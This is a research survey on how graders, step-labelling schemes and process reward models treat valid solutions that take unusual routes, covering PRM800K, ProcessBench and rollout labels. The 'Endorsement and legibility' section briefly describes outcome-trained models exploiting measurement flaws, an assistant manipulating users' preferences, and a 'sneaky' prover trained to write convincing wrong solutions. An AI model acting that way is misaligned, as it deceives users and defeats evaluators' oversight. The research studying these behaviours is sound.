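# Grading model reasoning when many different derivations are equally valid

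## Equally valid derivations and the kinds of grader

Language models solve mathematical and programming problems by writing out their reasoning, and developers grade that reasoning to compare and train models. A grader is any person, model or program that assigns a score or verdict to all or part of a solution. Most problems have several correct solutions, so a grader has to recognise sound reasoning in forms its builder may not have anticipated. A small counting problem shows the difficulty: how many of the integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5?

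Route A adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 10 multiples of 10 because they were counted twice, which gives 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. Route B counts the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 and subtracts them from 100. These are the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so there are 4 in each block of ten and 40 in all, and 100 − 40 = 60. Route C tests each of the 100 numbers and counts those divisible by 2 or 5, which is slow but valid.

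A route is the chain of ideas by which a solution reaches its conclusion. Two students who both add and then subtract the overlap share a route, even if one writes a paragraph and the other a line of symbols. A step is a part of the written solution that a grader scores separately, usually a line or a paragraph. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), explains that graders often split a solution at sentence ends or blank lines. Steps therefore depend partly on layout, and Route A may be one step in one model's format and four in another's.

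### Validity and usefulness

A step is valid if it follows from what precedes it, and useful if it helps to reach the goal. Lee and Hockenmaier, who call the second property utility, stress that neither implies the other. If a solution by Route A also remarks that there are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100, the remark is true and easy to derive but doesn't help to reach the answer. Conversely, a solution that miscounts the multiples of 5 as 10 and adds them to the 50 even numbers reaches the correct answer, 60, through a false statement. If the writer had put "10 odd multiples of 5", the same sum would have been a valid fourth route.

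Such lucky errors are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step solutions with the errors marked, where the share of correct answers that had invalid reasoning behind them reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

Usefulness can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, a step is useful if it follows a known correct solution. The survey's example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. A grader that has only this solution gives no credit for the step 6 − 4 = 2, although (5 + 7) × (6 − 4) also equals 24. Under the second definition, a step's usefulness is the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. This requires no reference solution, but the chance depends on which model completes the solution.

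Lee and Hockenmaier also separate validity from coherence. A step is coherent if the earlier steps have supplied what it needs. If someone following Route B states "4 per block" with no explanation, the step is valid, but a strict grader may still mark it down. Such judgements vary. For example, two groups of annotators working on the same science explanations disagreed about whether a near-trivial step was necessary.

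### When two solutions share a route

Routes A and B look clearly different, but mathematicians have no agreed test for when two proofs are the same. David Hilbert drafted a 24th problem in a notebook but left it off his famous 1900 list of open problems. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) separates the draft's question of what makes a proof simple from its question of when two proofs of one theorem are essentially the same. In Straßburger's translation in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, Hilbert asks mathematicians who have two routes to investigate "the whole area lying between these two routes".

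Straßburger counts four existing answers to the question of when two proofs are the same, two of them trivial. One trivial answer is that proofs are the same whenever they prove the same theorem, which makes Routes A, B and C one proof. The other is that they must match symbol for symbol, so a change of wording makes a new proof. A more serious proposal rewrites each proof into a standard form, without detours or auxiliary lemmas, and compares the results. Another treats proofs as arrows in a category, an algebraic structure, and counts them as the same if the arrows are equal. Neither approach has a broadly accepted definition for classical logic, the logic of everyday reasoning.

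Rewriting into standard form can also merge proofs that look very different. Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses topology, and Euclid's uses arithmetic, but removing the auxiliary lemmas from Furstenberg's proof leaves Euclid's. Similarly, any two programs that give the same output on every input can be treated as the same program. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* objects that this disregards complexity, since a loop that carries out Route C and a one-line formula for Route A would be the same program.

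Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, treated the difference between proofs as a matter of degree and compared 19 measures of distance against ten desirable properties. No measure had all ten. Measures based on the lemmas a proof relies on placed Furstenberg's proof far from Euclid's, but under a measure based on the prime number each proof produces, the two were identical on all 1,024 test inputs. Nikolaou then repeated the work in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In each of three pairs, the proofs differed only in how they were written up but still had different standard forms, whereas Lean's own notion of equality treats all proofs of a statement as equal. Nikolaou alone judged which proofs ought to count as close, and no panel of mathematicians confirmed those judgements.

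A panel might not have settled much, since experts can disagree about whether two proofs are the same. Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, describes a dispute over Fukaya and Ono's 1996 proof of Arnold's conjecture. When McDuff and Wehrheim published a revised version, Fukaya saw only minor technical differences, while others thought the clarifications too substantial to dismiss. Wagner doubts that fixed criteria would resolve such cases and treats sameness as a judgement that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

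A stated convention for sorting the solutions to a problem is probably enough for studying graders. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted human solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 families. They put two solutions in different families if the decisive step that structures the argument differed, and ignored differences in algebraic manipulation, order of computation or style of explanation. On 30 of the problems, pairs of coders working independently agreed on 93.3% of their judgements, after the researchers matched the different names the coders used.

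The convention still involves choices. One of the problems asks how many towers of 8 cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. Yang and colleagues recognise two families of solutions. One matches each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes, and the other splits the count by the colour of the cube left over. They classify complementary counting as casework, along with a model's solution by inclusion–exclusion, which is the method Route A uses. The same convention could easily put Routes A and B in one family, and a study that adopted it would then miss a grader that accepts A and rejects B. Roza Leikin's criteria from mathematics education, which *The state of South African mathematics education* quotes, are finer. They separate solutions by how they represent a concept, by the definitions and theorems they use, or by the branch of mathematics that supplies their tools.

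### The kinds of grader

A final-answer check compares the solution's answer with the known correct one, whatever the route. Routes A, B and C therefore all pass, as does the miscount that happens to reach 60. The comparison may be strict or lenient. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for some question sets, a program that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent for others, and, for a third group, a language model that is given the question and both answers but none of the reasoning. A correct answer can still fail because of its form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, cites an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The route can also affect the form. Someone who solves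 the tower problem by rearranging nine cubes may stop at 9!/(2!3!4!), while casework ends in 1,260.

A step scorer takes a problem and a solution divided into steps, and scores each step. The scorer may be a person, a general language model with grading instructions, or a process reward model (PRM), a model trained for this job. The scorer's instructions don't have to mention any particular derivation. But a trained scorer learns from labels on earlier solutions, so its scoring relies on new solutions resembling those.

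Comparison with a reference gives the grader a known correct solution and assumes that correct work will share its content. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for grading final answers to open-ended questions, in which a model must identify the key points of the reference answer and check that the candidate contains all of them. If the same instruction were applied to whole derivations, with Route A as the reference, the grader would look for the 50 even numbers, the 20 multiples of 5 and their overlap, none of which appear in Route B.

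A marking scheme is a problem-specific list of achievements and faults with points attached, which the grader applies to the written solution. It works only if every valid derivation includes the listed steps or the list covers the alternatives. Marking schemes can be useful in training. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model trained on marking-scheme scores solved more problems than one trained on final answers alone, and fewer of its correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

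A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every inference follows from fixed logical rules. It can accept any valid derivation that someone can express in that language. However, as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not encode the intended problem.

Program tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its behavior with what the test author expected. They don't depend on how the program works inside, but a correct program can fail if the author expected something the specification doesn't require. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models write test suites in a single attempt, without extended reasoning, and found that the suites accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The models had added requirements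 that were not in the specification.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well models review a list of acceptable answers. The models noticed planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions, because a reviewer can challenge an entry on the page but has to think of a missing alternative to notice its absence. This applies equally to people who write references and marking schemes.

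### Two error rates and the gap between routes

A grader can err in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- False-rejection rate = P(grader rejects | solution is valid)
- False-acceptance rate = P(grader accepts | solution is invalid)

The vertical bar means "given that", so one rate is a share of the valid solutions only, and the other is a share of the invalid ones. For a grader that awards points, a score below a chosen threshold counts as a rejection. Gupta and Joshi use the same definitions and add that the standard for validity is a choice. Accepting the miscount that reaches 60 is correct if only the final answer matters, but it is a false acceptance if the reasoning matters.

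Neither rate shows whether a grader treats routes alike. The quantity for that is a difference between two false-rejection rates:

gap = P(rejects | valid, unusual route) − P(rejects | valid, usual route)

A study has to state whether the "usual" route is the one most solutions take or the one the grader's own reference follows. Gupta and Joshi treat an error as random if it is independent of the problem and the response once their correctness is fixed, and as systematic if it depends on some property of the response. Random false rejections affect all routes equally, so they create no gap between usual and unusual routes. A gap that persists across comparable solutions is a systematic error that depends on the route.

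Overall error rates can obscure a large difference in how a grader treats two valid routes. As an invented example, suppose a grader marks 1,000 valid solutions, 900 by Route A and 100 by Route B, and rejects 18 of the first group and 40 of the second. Its false-rejection rates are 2% and 40%, a gap of 38 percentage points, but its overall false-rejection rate is only 5.8%. If it also marks 1,000 invalid solutions and accepts 50 of them, it marks 94.6% of the 2,000 solutions correctly.

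Published agreement figures can hide even the overall false-rejection rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model marked answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the model rejected 15% of these (10.8% of all answers). It accepted about 3% of the answers the humans rejected. Some of the answers the model rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

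Rank correlation, which measures whether a grader orders solutions as human markers do, is no more revealing. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested graders on 1,151 physics questions, giving them either a correct or a deliberately false reference solution. With the false one, Claude Opus 4.5's correlation with human marks fell from 0.885 to 0.719. Its marks became much less accurate, but it still mostly ranked good answers above bad ones.

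Measuring the gap therefore requires valid solutions labeled by route. Preferably, these include several routes to the same problem at similar length, since a harder problem or a longer text could otherwise explain the extra rejections. Such labels are expensive and imperfect. Yang and colleagues had two language models label 924 solutions, then had people check samples on which the models agreed. The reviewers agreed with the models on validity in 99.6% of cases and on the route in 84.7%. Solutions with the wrong route label mix the two groups and usually make a real gap look smaller. Researchers also cannot list all the routes in advance. Across the 80 problems, four models produced 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human collection.

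## Step labels written by human annotators

Human annotators produced the labels for the early step scorers by reading model-written solutions line by line. Developers wanted these labels for process supervision, which means training or selecting a model by scores on its reasoning steps, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers counted all earlier steps as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect.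 This gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

In the study by Uesato and colleagues, only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators. When two of them labeled the same training solution, they chose the same first error 92% of the time. They were less consistent on solutions with a correct final answer. Two raters agreed on whether all the reasoning was sound in 87% of those cases, but chance would have produced most of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34, compared with 0.915 on the training solutions. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while errors behind a correct answer are subtler. Annotators are therefore likely to be less consistent on valid solutions that take an unusual route, since these normally have a correct answer.

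### The PRM800K labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Annotators labeled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so a correct step can be negative if it is hard to verify or a poor idea.

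OpenAI released the annotators' instructions with the data. The instructions for the project's main phase use the labels Great, Okay and Bad, and they allow for unusual attempts. Great steps are "reasonable things a smart human might try while solving the problem". A direction that eventually fails can still be Great if the failure isn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. Okay is for steps that repeat a fact, offer encouragement or stall. Announcing a method, common or rare, makes no progress by itself, and in OpenAI's sample record an annotator gave a neutral label to a step that only proposed factoring both numbers into primes.

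The instructions are stricter about checking. An annotator should need "no more than about 30 seconds" to verify a step, and a step is Bad if it requires pencil and paper or depends on a theorem too obscure for a quick web search. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, has nearly the same rule and labels a step BAD if verifying it takes "detailed calculations or obscure references".

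In the main phase, Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop at the first negative step because they wanted a simple comparison with outcome supervision. Under this rule, process and outcome supervision give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping early also saves labor. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give another reason to stop, that later labels have no clear meaning. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 and then does correct algebra with that value, the algebra is valid but useless for solving the problem. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had annotators label every step and counted any step derived from a mistake as incorrect.

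The rule makes a false rejection more harmful. Suppose an annotator wrongly rejects the third step of a valid ten-step solution. Under the DeepMind scheme, the solution contributes eight false "incorrect" labels. In PRM800K, it contributes one, and the last seven steps get no label. In both cases, a scorer trained on the data gets no signal that those seven steps were valid.

### What the 2023 comparison measured

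Lightman and colleagues tested their scorers by best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n solutions and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. They set aside 500 MATH problems and had a single model built on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each. A program checked the final answer of the chosen solution. The scorer trained on step labels chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

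The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the kind of label was not the only difference. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step scorer labeled the same solutions for several small scorers. The small scorers trained on step labels again did better. The advantage also held on recent science and mathematics exams, where the large step scorer reached 72.9% and the outcome scorer 63.8%.

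These results measure selection, which requires only one good solution per problem. If 950 of the sampled solutions follow Route A from the earlier counting problem and 50 follow Route B, a scorer can rank every Route B solution last and still choose a correct solution each time.

One example suggests that the scorer could recognise uncommon correct solutions. The generator simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in only 0.1% of its attempts, and the scorer's top choice was one of them, a chain of trigonometric identities in an unobvious order. But Lightman and colleagues cherry-picked the example, and the generator may have failed so often because it made mistakes in the usual derivation, not because the correct solution is uncommon.

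### Where step labels can favor a familiar route

In principle, a step label can be neutral between routes. In its simplest form the rule is:

step k is correct if it follows from the problem and steps 1 to k − 1

The rule contains no reference solution, so an annotator can check each line of Route B without having thought of Route A. A careful annotator with unlimited time and knowledge would accept every step of Routes A, B and C.

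Under PRM800K's rules, annotators must mark a step Bad if they can't verify it, even after a quick lookup, so the labels depend partly on what annotators know. Route B, for example, could use Euler's function φ, which counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n except 1: φ(10) = 4, so 40 numbers up to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. An annotator who has never met φ can look it up quickly and accept the step. If the solution used a little-known theorem that the annotator couldn't verify, they would have to mark the step Bad even though it was valid. The rule reduces false acceptances by keeping annotators from approving steps they can't check, but the valid steps it rejects are mainly those that use unfamiliar methods.

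Showing annotators a reference solution helps them follow the problem but may tie them to one method. Lightman and colleagues supplied only the final answer, to avoid "biasing them towards one particular path to the solution". In *AutoPRM* (2024), as in the DeepMind project, annotators instead compared the model's work with a standard solution. Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions, though their guidelines include a reminder that a question may have several valid approaches. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators may see an official solution together with models' assessments of the proof, including predictions of the first error. They are told not to trust these by default, but if the models misjudge an unusual step, the annotator starts from a wrong suggestion.

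Uesato and colleagues came close to observing the bias directly. At first they asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step, but some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. They dropped the task, partly for this reason. They list this as a preliminary observation and don't give a count, and it concerns the corrections annotators wrote, so it doesn't show that annotators also mislabeled steps. Withholding the reference solution has a drawback too. PRM800K annotators who got stuck could give up on a problem, and OpenAI left labels from unfinished tasks out of training. Hard-to-follow solutions may therefore be missing from the training data even though no one marked them wrong.

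The neutral label creates a different difficulty. One example in OpenAI's instructions is a solution that looks for the last digit of 2^10000 by listing powers of 2. Annotators should rate the first few powers Great but switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, because the solution is "just stalling on making the critical observation" that the digits repeat. They could easily rate steps in Route C Okay for the same reason, since it tests 100 numbers one by one, although its list is short enough to finish.

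Whoever trains a scorer must then decide whether neutral steps count as positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive. Counting them as negative lowered best-of-n accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.4%, but for a solution like Route C, the choice could decide whether most steps count as right or wrong. Judgements of usefulness are also less stable than judgements of correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of step labels that a language model wrote for search-and-answer tasks. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added "new useful information".

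Layout also affects the labels. Three inferences that would each pass the 30-second test may fail it when combined on one line, so a model that writes compactly risks more negative labels than one that spells everything out. Uesato and colleagues show a solution about starfish and sea horses that they considered correct, but an annotator marked it wrong because of a blank step before the final answer.

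Annotators can only label the solutions they receive, and all the solutions in PRM800K come from one model. In the main phase, OpenAI ranked the model's solutions with the current step scorer and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, since the scorer had misjudged at least one step in each. This used the annotators' time efficiently. In a simulation with small scorers, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar strategy.

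It also left few complete, valid solutions. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions end correctly, or roughly one per problem on average. The incorrect ones still contain many valid steps, but for many problems the dataset has at most one complete, valid solution. Ranking by score probably adds to the imbalance. If the current scorer underrates a method, solutions that use it rank low, and annotators seldom see them to correct the mistake. Labels can also be generated automatically by having a model finish partial solutions. This avoids the problem of annotators being unfamiliar with a method, but the labels then depend on what that model can finish.

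### How ProcessBench sets the standard

Developers usually test step graders on ProcessBench, and papers such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still report results on it. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. For each solution, a grader must name the earliest incorrect step or report that there is none.

Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions with twelve models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Some models wrote many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so the researchers used a language model to divide every solution again into comparable steps. This reduces differences in layout, but the step boundaries in every derivation then depend on one model.

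Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam. They looked for mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, and for missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. When they were unsure of the correct approach, they worked more slowly and the quality of their labels fell. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, but still told them to check the model's work step by step.

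Three annotators labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded any solution on which no three annotators agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions overall. They also removed the rare solutions in which annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong.

ProcessBench's agreement figures indirectly measure how often human annotators reject valid solutions. The first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the grade-school solutions that were finally judged error-free, but on only 80.1% of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest problem set. So for about a fifth of the valid Omni-MATH solutions, at least one of the first three annotators had reported an error that the final verdict rejected. Zheng and colleagues don't break these disagreements down by method, so we can't tell how many arose from unusual methods.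 The benchmark also excludes valid solutions that divided the annotators more deeply. If unfamiliar methods cause more disagreement, ProcessBench underrepresents the solutions on which graders most need testing.

ProcessBench's main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on solutions without. A grader with accuracies of 80% and 60% scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69. The second accuracy is one minus the false-rejection rate, so ProcessBench measures how often a grader rejects valid work, but it can't show whether those rejections are concentrated on particular methods. Its sample record lists the problem, the model, the steps, whether the final answer is correct and the position of the first error, but not the method. Zheng and colleagues rate the benchmark's "solution diversity" by counting the models that wrote the solutions. PRM800K's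 sample record also omits the method. To measure how false-rejection rates differ between methods, researchers could start by labeling the method used in each of ProcessBench's 1,179 error-free solutions.

Some apparent false rejections are differences in standards. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader on labels that mark the first unjustified step, even if that step is true. During training, the number of ProcessBench solutions where the grader flagged a step before the labeled error rose from 158 to 379. ProcessBench counts all of these as mistakes, but some may be correct under the stricter standard.

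### Endorsement and legibility

Lightman and colleagues defend process supervision for its safety as well as its accuracy. They argue that it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans" and so makes their reasoning easier to interpret. A model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how people measure those outcomes. Uesato and colleagues add that an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could gain by manipulating them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

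The DeepMind experiments gave this view some support. A model trained only on final answers and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with correct answers, raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. One faulty solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer. The difference between the models is uncertain, because the second model's rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% depending on whether both raters or only one had to find an error. The rates also depend on human judgement, so a valid step that a rater found strange would count against the model.

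Step labels based on endorsement are limited because people can only endorse what they understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where engineers can reward a layout for low power consumption and small area without knowing why it works, but would need detailed expert knowledge to reward each design decision. A rater with half a minute per step is even more limited, and may largely endorse the steps they recognise. Rejecting unfamiliar steps is easiest to justify when nobody can check the result in another way, because a step that no one can verify gives little reason for trust even if it is valid. When a reliable independent check exists, rejecting unfamiliar steps mostly discards good work.

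In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model directly to write solutions that are easy to check. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

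The researchers then trained the model, the prover, against a much smaller verifier. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect but convincing ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could before any of this training, and the prover was much more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

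Their formal goal has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: for every problem, the verifier rejects any incorrect solution from any prover of the same class.

Soundness covers every prover in the class, but completeness covers only the solutions that one helpful prover writes. If that prover always uses Route A, a verifier that accepts Route A and rejects everything else would satisfy both conditions. A verifier can therefore satisfy completeness and still reject a high proportion of correct solutions that take other routes.

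The reward that worked best in the experiments could narrow the range of methods a prover uses. It gave −1 to any solution whose verifier score was at or below the average for its batch, even if the solution was correct and the prover was in its helpful role. If the verifier scored an unusual method too low, the prover would learn to avoid it. Kirchner and colleagues measured accuracy and ease of checking, which would not reveal this narrowing.

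More recent labeling projects require some legibility for a solution to count as correct. Pandit and colleagues gave no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solution had justified Y and applied it properly. The rules in *AdvancedMathBench* let a proof cite standard results if it meets their conditions, but treat plausible but unsupported assertions conservatively. A writer using any method can usually satisfy such rules by adding the missing argument, so they are fairer to unusual methods than a time limit is. They still favor methods whose main results count as standard, because other methods need longer proofs. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning a model uses to find an answer from the proof it gives to a checker. The model could then search with any method, though the proof would still have to be in a form the checker accepts.

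## Step labels estimated by letting a model finish the solution

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many developers estimate step labels automatically. A model tries several times to finish a partial solution, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer becomes the label. This is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied it to mathematical solutions, and many later projects copied its version.

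### How rollouts become labels

To label step t, a program cuts off everything after it and passes the problem and steps 1 to t to a language model, the completer. The completer writes K continuations, called rollouts, and each ends in a final answer. If M of these answers match the known one, the step gets one of two labels:

- Soft label = M / K
- Hard label = 1 if M is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

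Suppose a solution by Route B has just stated that 40 of the numbers up to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. If five of eight rollouts go on to reach 60, the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. A rollout that reaches 60 counts as a success even if it doesn't use the step, for example by counting the multiples of 2 and 5 from scratch instead of subtracting 40 from 100.

Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and trained their scorer on hard labels. Because they didn't have to pay annotators, they could label about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems. But the method takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) presents OmegaPRM, which reduces the computing with a binary search. Sun, Du and colleagues describe the search in *An Efficient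 and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). Given a solution with a wrong answer, the program runs rollouts from a step in the middle. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the program looks for the first error in the later half of the solution. Otherwise, it looks in the earlier half. It labels the steps before the error it finds as correct and the rest as incorrect.

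A scorer trained on OmegaPRM's labels helped Gemini Pro solve 69.4% of 500 MATH problems by weighted voting, compared with 67.2% for plain majority voting. But as in the DeepMind project, wrongly rejecting one step also mislabels any valid steps after it, which the search never tests.

The labels also measure something different from what annotators judge. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is the second definition of usefulness from the start of this report. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between process reward models, which should assess whether the current step is correct, and value models, which predict whether the solution will eventually succeed. Training on rollout labels produces a value model, even when developers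 want a process reward model.

### Valid steps the completer can't finish

If the completer succeeds from a valid step with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of a false rejection is easy to calculate:

P(hard label is 0) = (1 − p)^K

| Completer's success rate from the step | Labeled wrong with 8 rollouts | Labeled wrong with 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
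| 10% | 43% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |

The formula does not include the step's validity. Suppose a problem has two valid first steps, and the completer succeeds half the time from one and 5% of the time from the other. With eight rollouts, the false-rejection rates differ by about 66 percentage points, entirely because the completer is better at finishing from one step than from the other. Soft labels also differ, averaging 0.5 for one step and 0.05 for the other.

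The chance of a wrong label also grows with the number of steps. A valid step with a 30% success rate has a 6% chance of being labeled wrong, but over five such steps in a row, the chance of at least one wrong label is 26%.

Adding rollouts makes both valid and invalid steps more likely to get a positive label. If the completer can repair a wrong step in 5% of its attempts, the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% of the time with 32. Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts agreed with theirs in 86% of cases, but agreement fell as they added rollouts, and their analysis suggested that false positives were the cause.

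An unusual step doesn't necessarily lower the completer's success rate, because the completer can continue the unfamiliar argument or drop it and solve the problem its own way. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests these two abilities separately. Guidability is a model's ability to build on another model's helpful partial reasoning and do better than it would alone. Recoverability is its ability to resist a misleading passage and return to earlier reasoning. High guidability should make a completer's labels fairer to unfamiliar routes. Recoverability has mixed effects, because a completer that can abandon an unfamiliar argument can also abandon a wrong one and reach the right answer, which gives the wrong step a positive label.

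There is some evidence that a completer's familiarity with the material affects its labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels moved much further from the human ones. That experiment varied which questions the completer had seen, but not the solution route. Sun and colleagues address the route more directly. They compared rollout estimates with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K and suggest that some correct steps slightly disrupt the completer "due to unconventional reasoning". They don't report how many of the steps were unconventional, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been measured.

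Routine steps can get low scores too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer trained on rollout labels that gave one conversion from base 3 a score of 91 out of 100 and the next a score of 40, although both were correct and used the same method. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a step is unusual.

### Wrong steps the completer repairs

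The opposite error occurs when a rollout corrects the step it is supposed to test. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the sixth step of a solution contains an obvious mistake, but the completer fixes it and reaches the right answer. Scorers trained on such labels can learn to score wrong steps too highly. Xie and colleagues discuss a step that treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and one such scorer gave that step 89 out of 100.

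Xie and colleagues try to remove these false acceptances before counting the successes. A second language model reads each successful rollout and looks for a later passage that explicitly corrects the step. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure. On a sample of human-labeled steps from PRM800K, hard labels without this check were right 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the rollouts. With the check, using the larger of two judge models, 67–71% were right.

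This correction only changes successes to failures, so it can't restore a valid step that was rejected because the completer failed to finish the solution from it. It could also add false rejections. If the completer switches from an unfamiliar method to one it can finish, the judge may misclassify the switch as correcting an error. Xie and colleagues don't report testing this case.

They deal with wrongly rejected steps in a second stage, during training. They train a scorer on the corrected labels and compare its score for each step with the step's label. Where the two differ by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score, and then they retrain the scorer. Three rounds of this can restore a valid step if the scorer has learned from similar steps to score it highly. If a method is rare and most of its steps have low labels, the scorer will probably score those steps low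 too, so their labels will stay low.

The results on ProcessBench fit this concern, although they aren't broken down by method. With plain rollout labels, the scorer found the first error in 12.6% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions, and with the full procedure it did so in 35.8%. The share of error-free solutions it accepted barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%. On the even harder Omni-MATH problems, that share rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. Most of the improvement comes from catching more errors, and the scorer still rejects about two in five error-free olympiad solutions.

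### Adjusting for the difficulty of the question

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied where rollout labels are wrong. It used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as completers and ran eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions. Each model also answered every question 16 times from scratch. The paper calls the share of correct answers the model's "self-confidence" on that question.

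When the rollouts placed the first error too early, rejecting a valid step, the completer usually had low self-confidence on the question. When they placed it too late with the stronger Qwen models, it was mostly on questions that were easy for the completer, where it could repair mistakes. Late placements were more evenly spread with the Llama models.

Ding and colleagues therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate on the whole question:

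adjusted label = min(success after the step / success from scratch, 1)

Suppose a completer solves a hard question 20% of the time, both from the start and after a valid first step. The plain soft label for that step is 0.2, which makes the step look bad. The adjusted label is 1, which correctly accounts for the completer's weakness on the question before the step.

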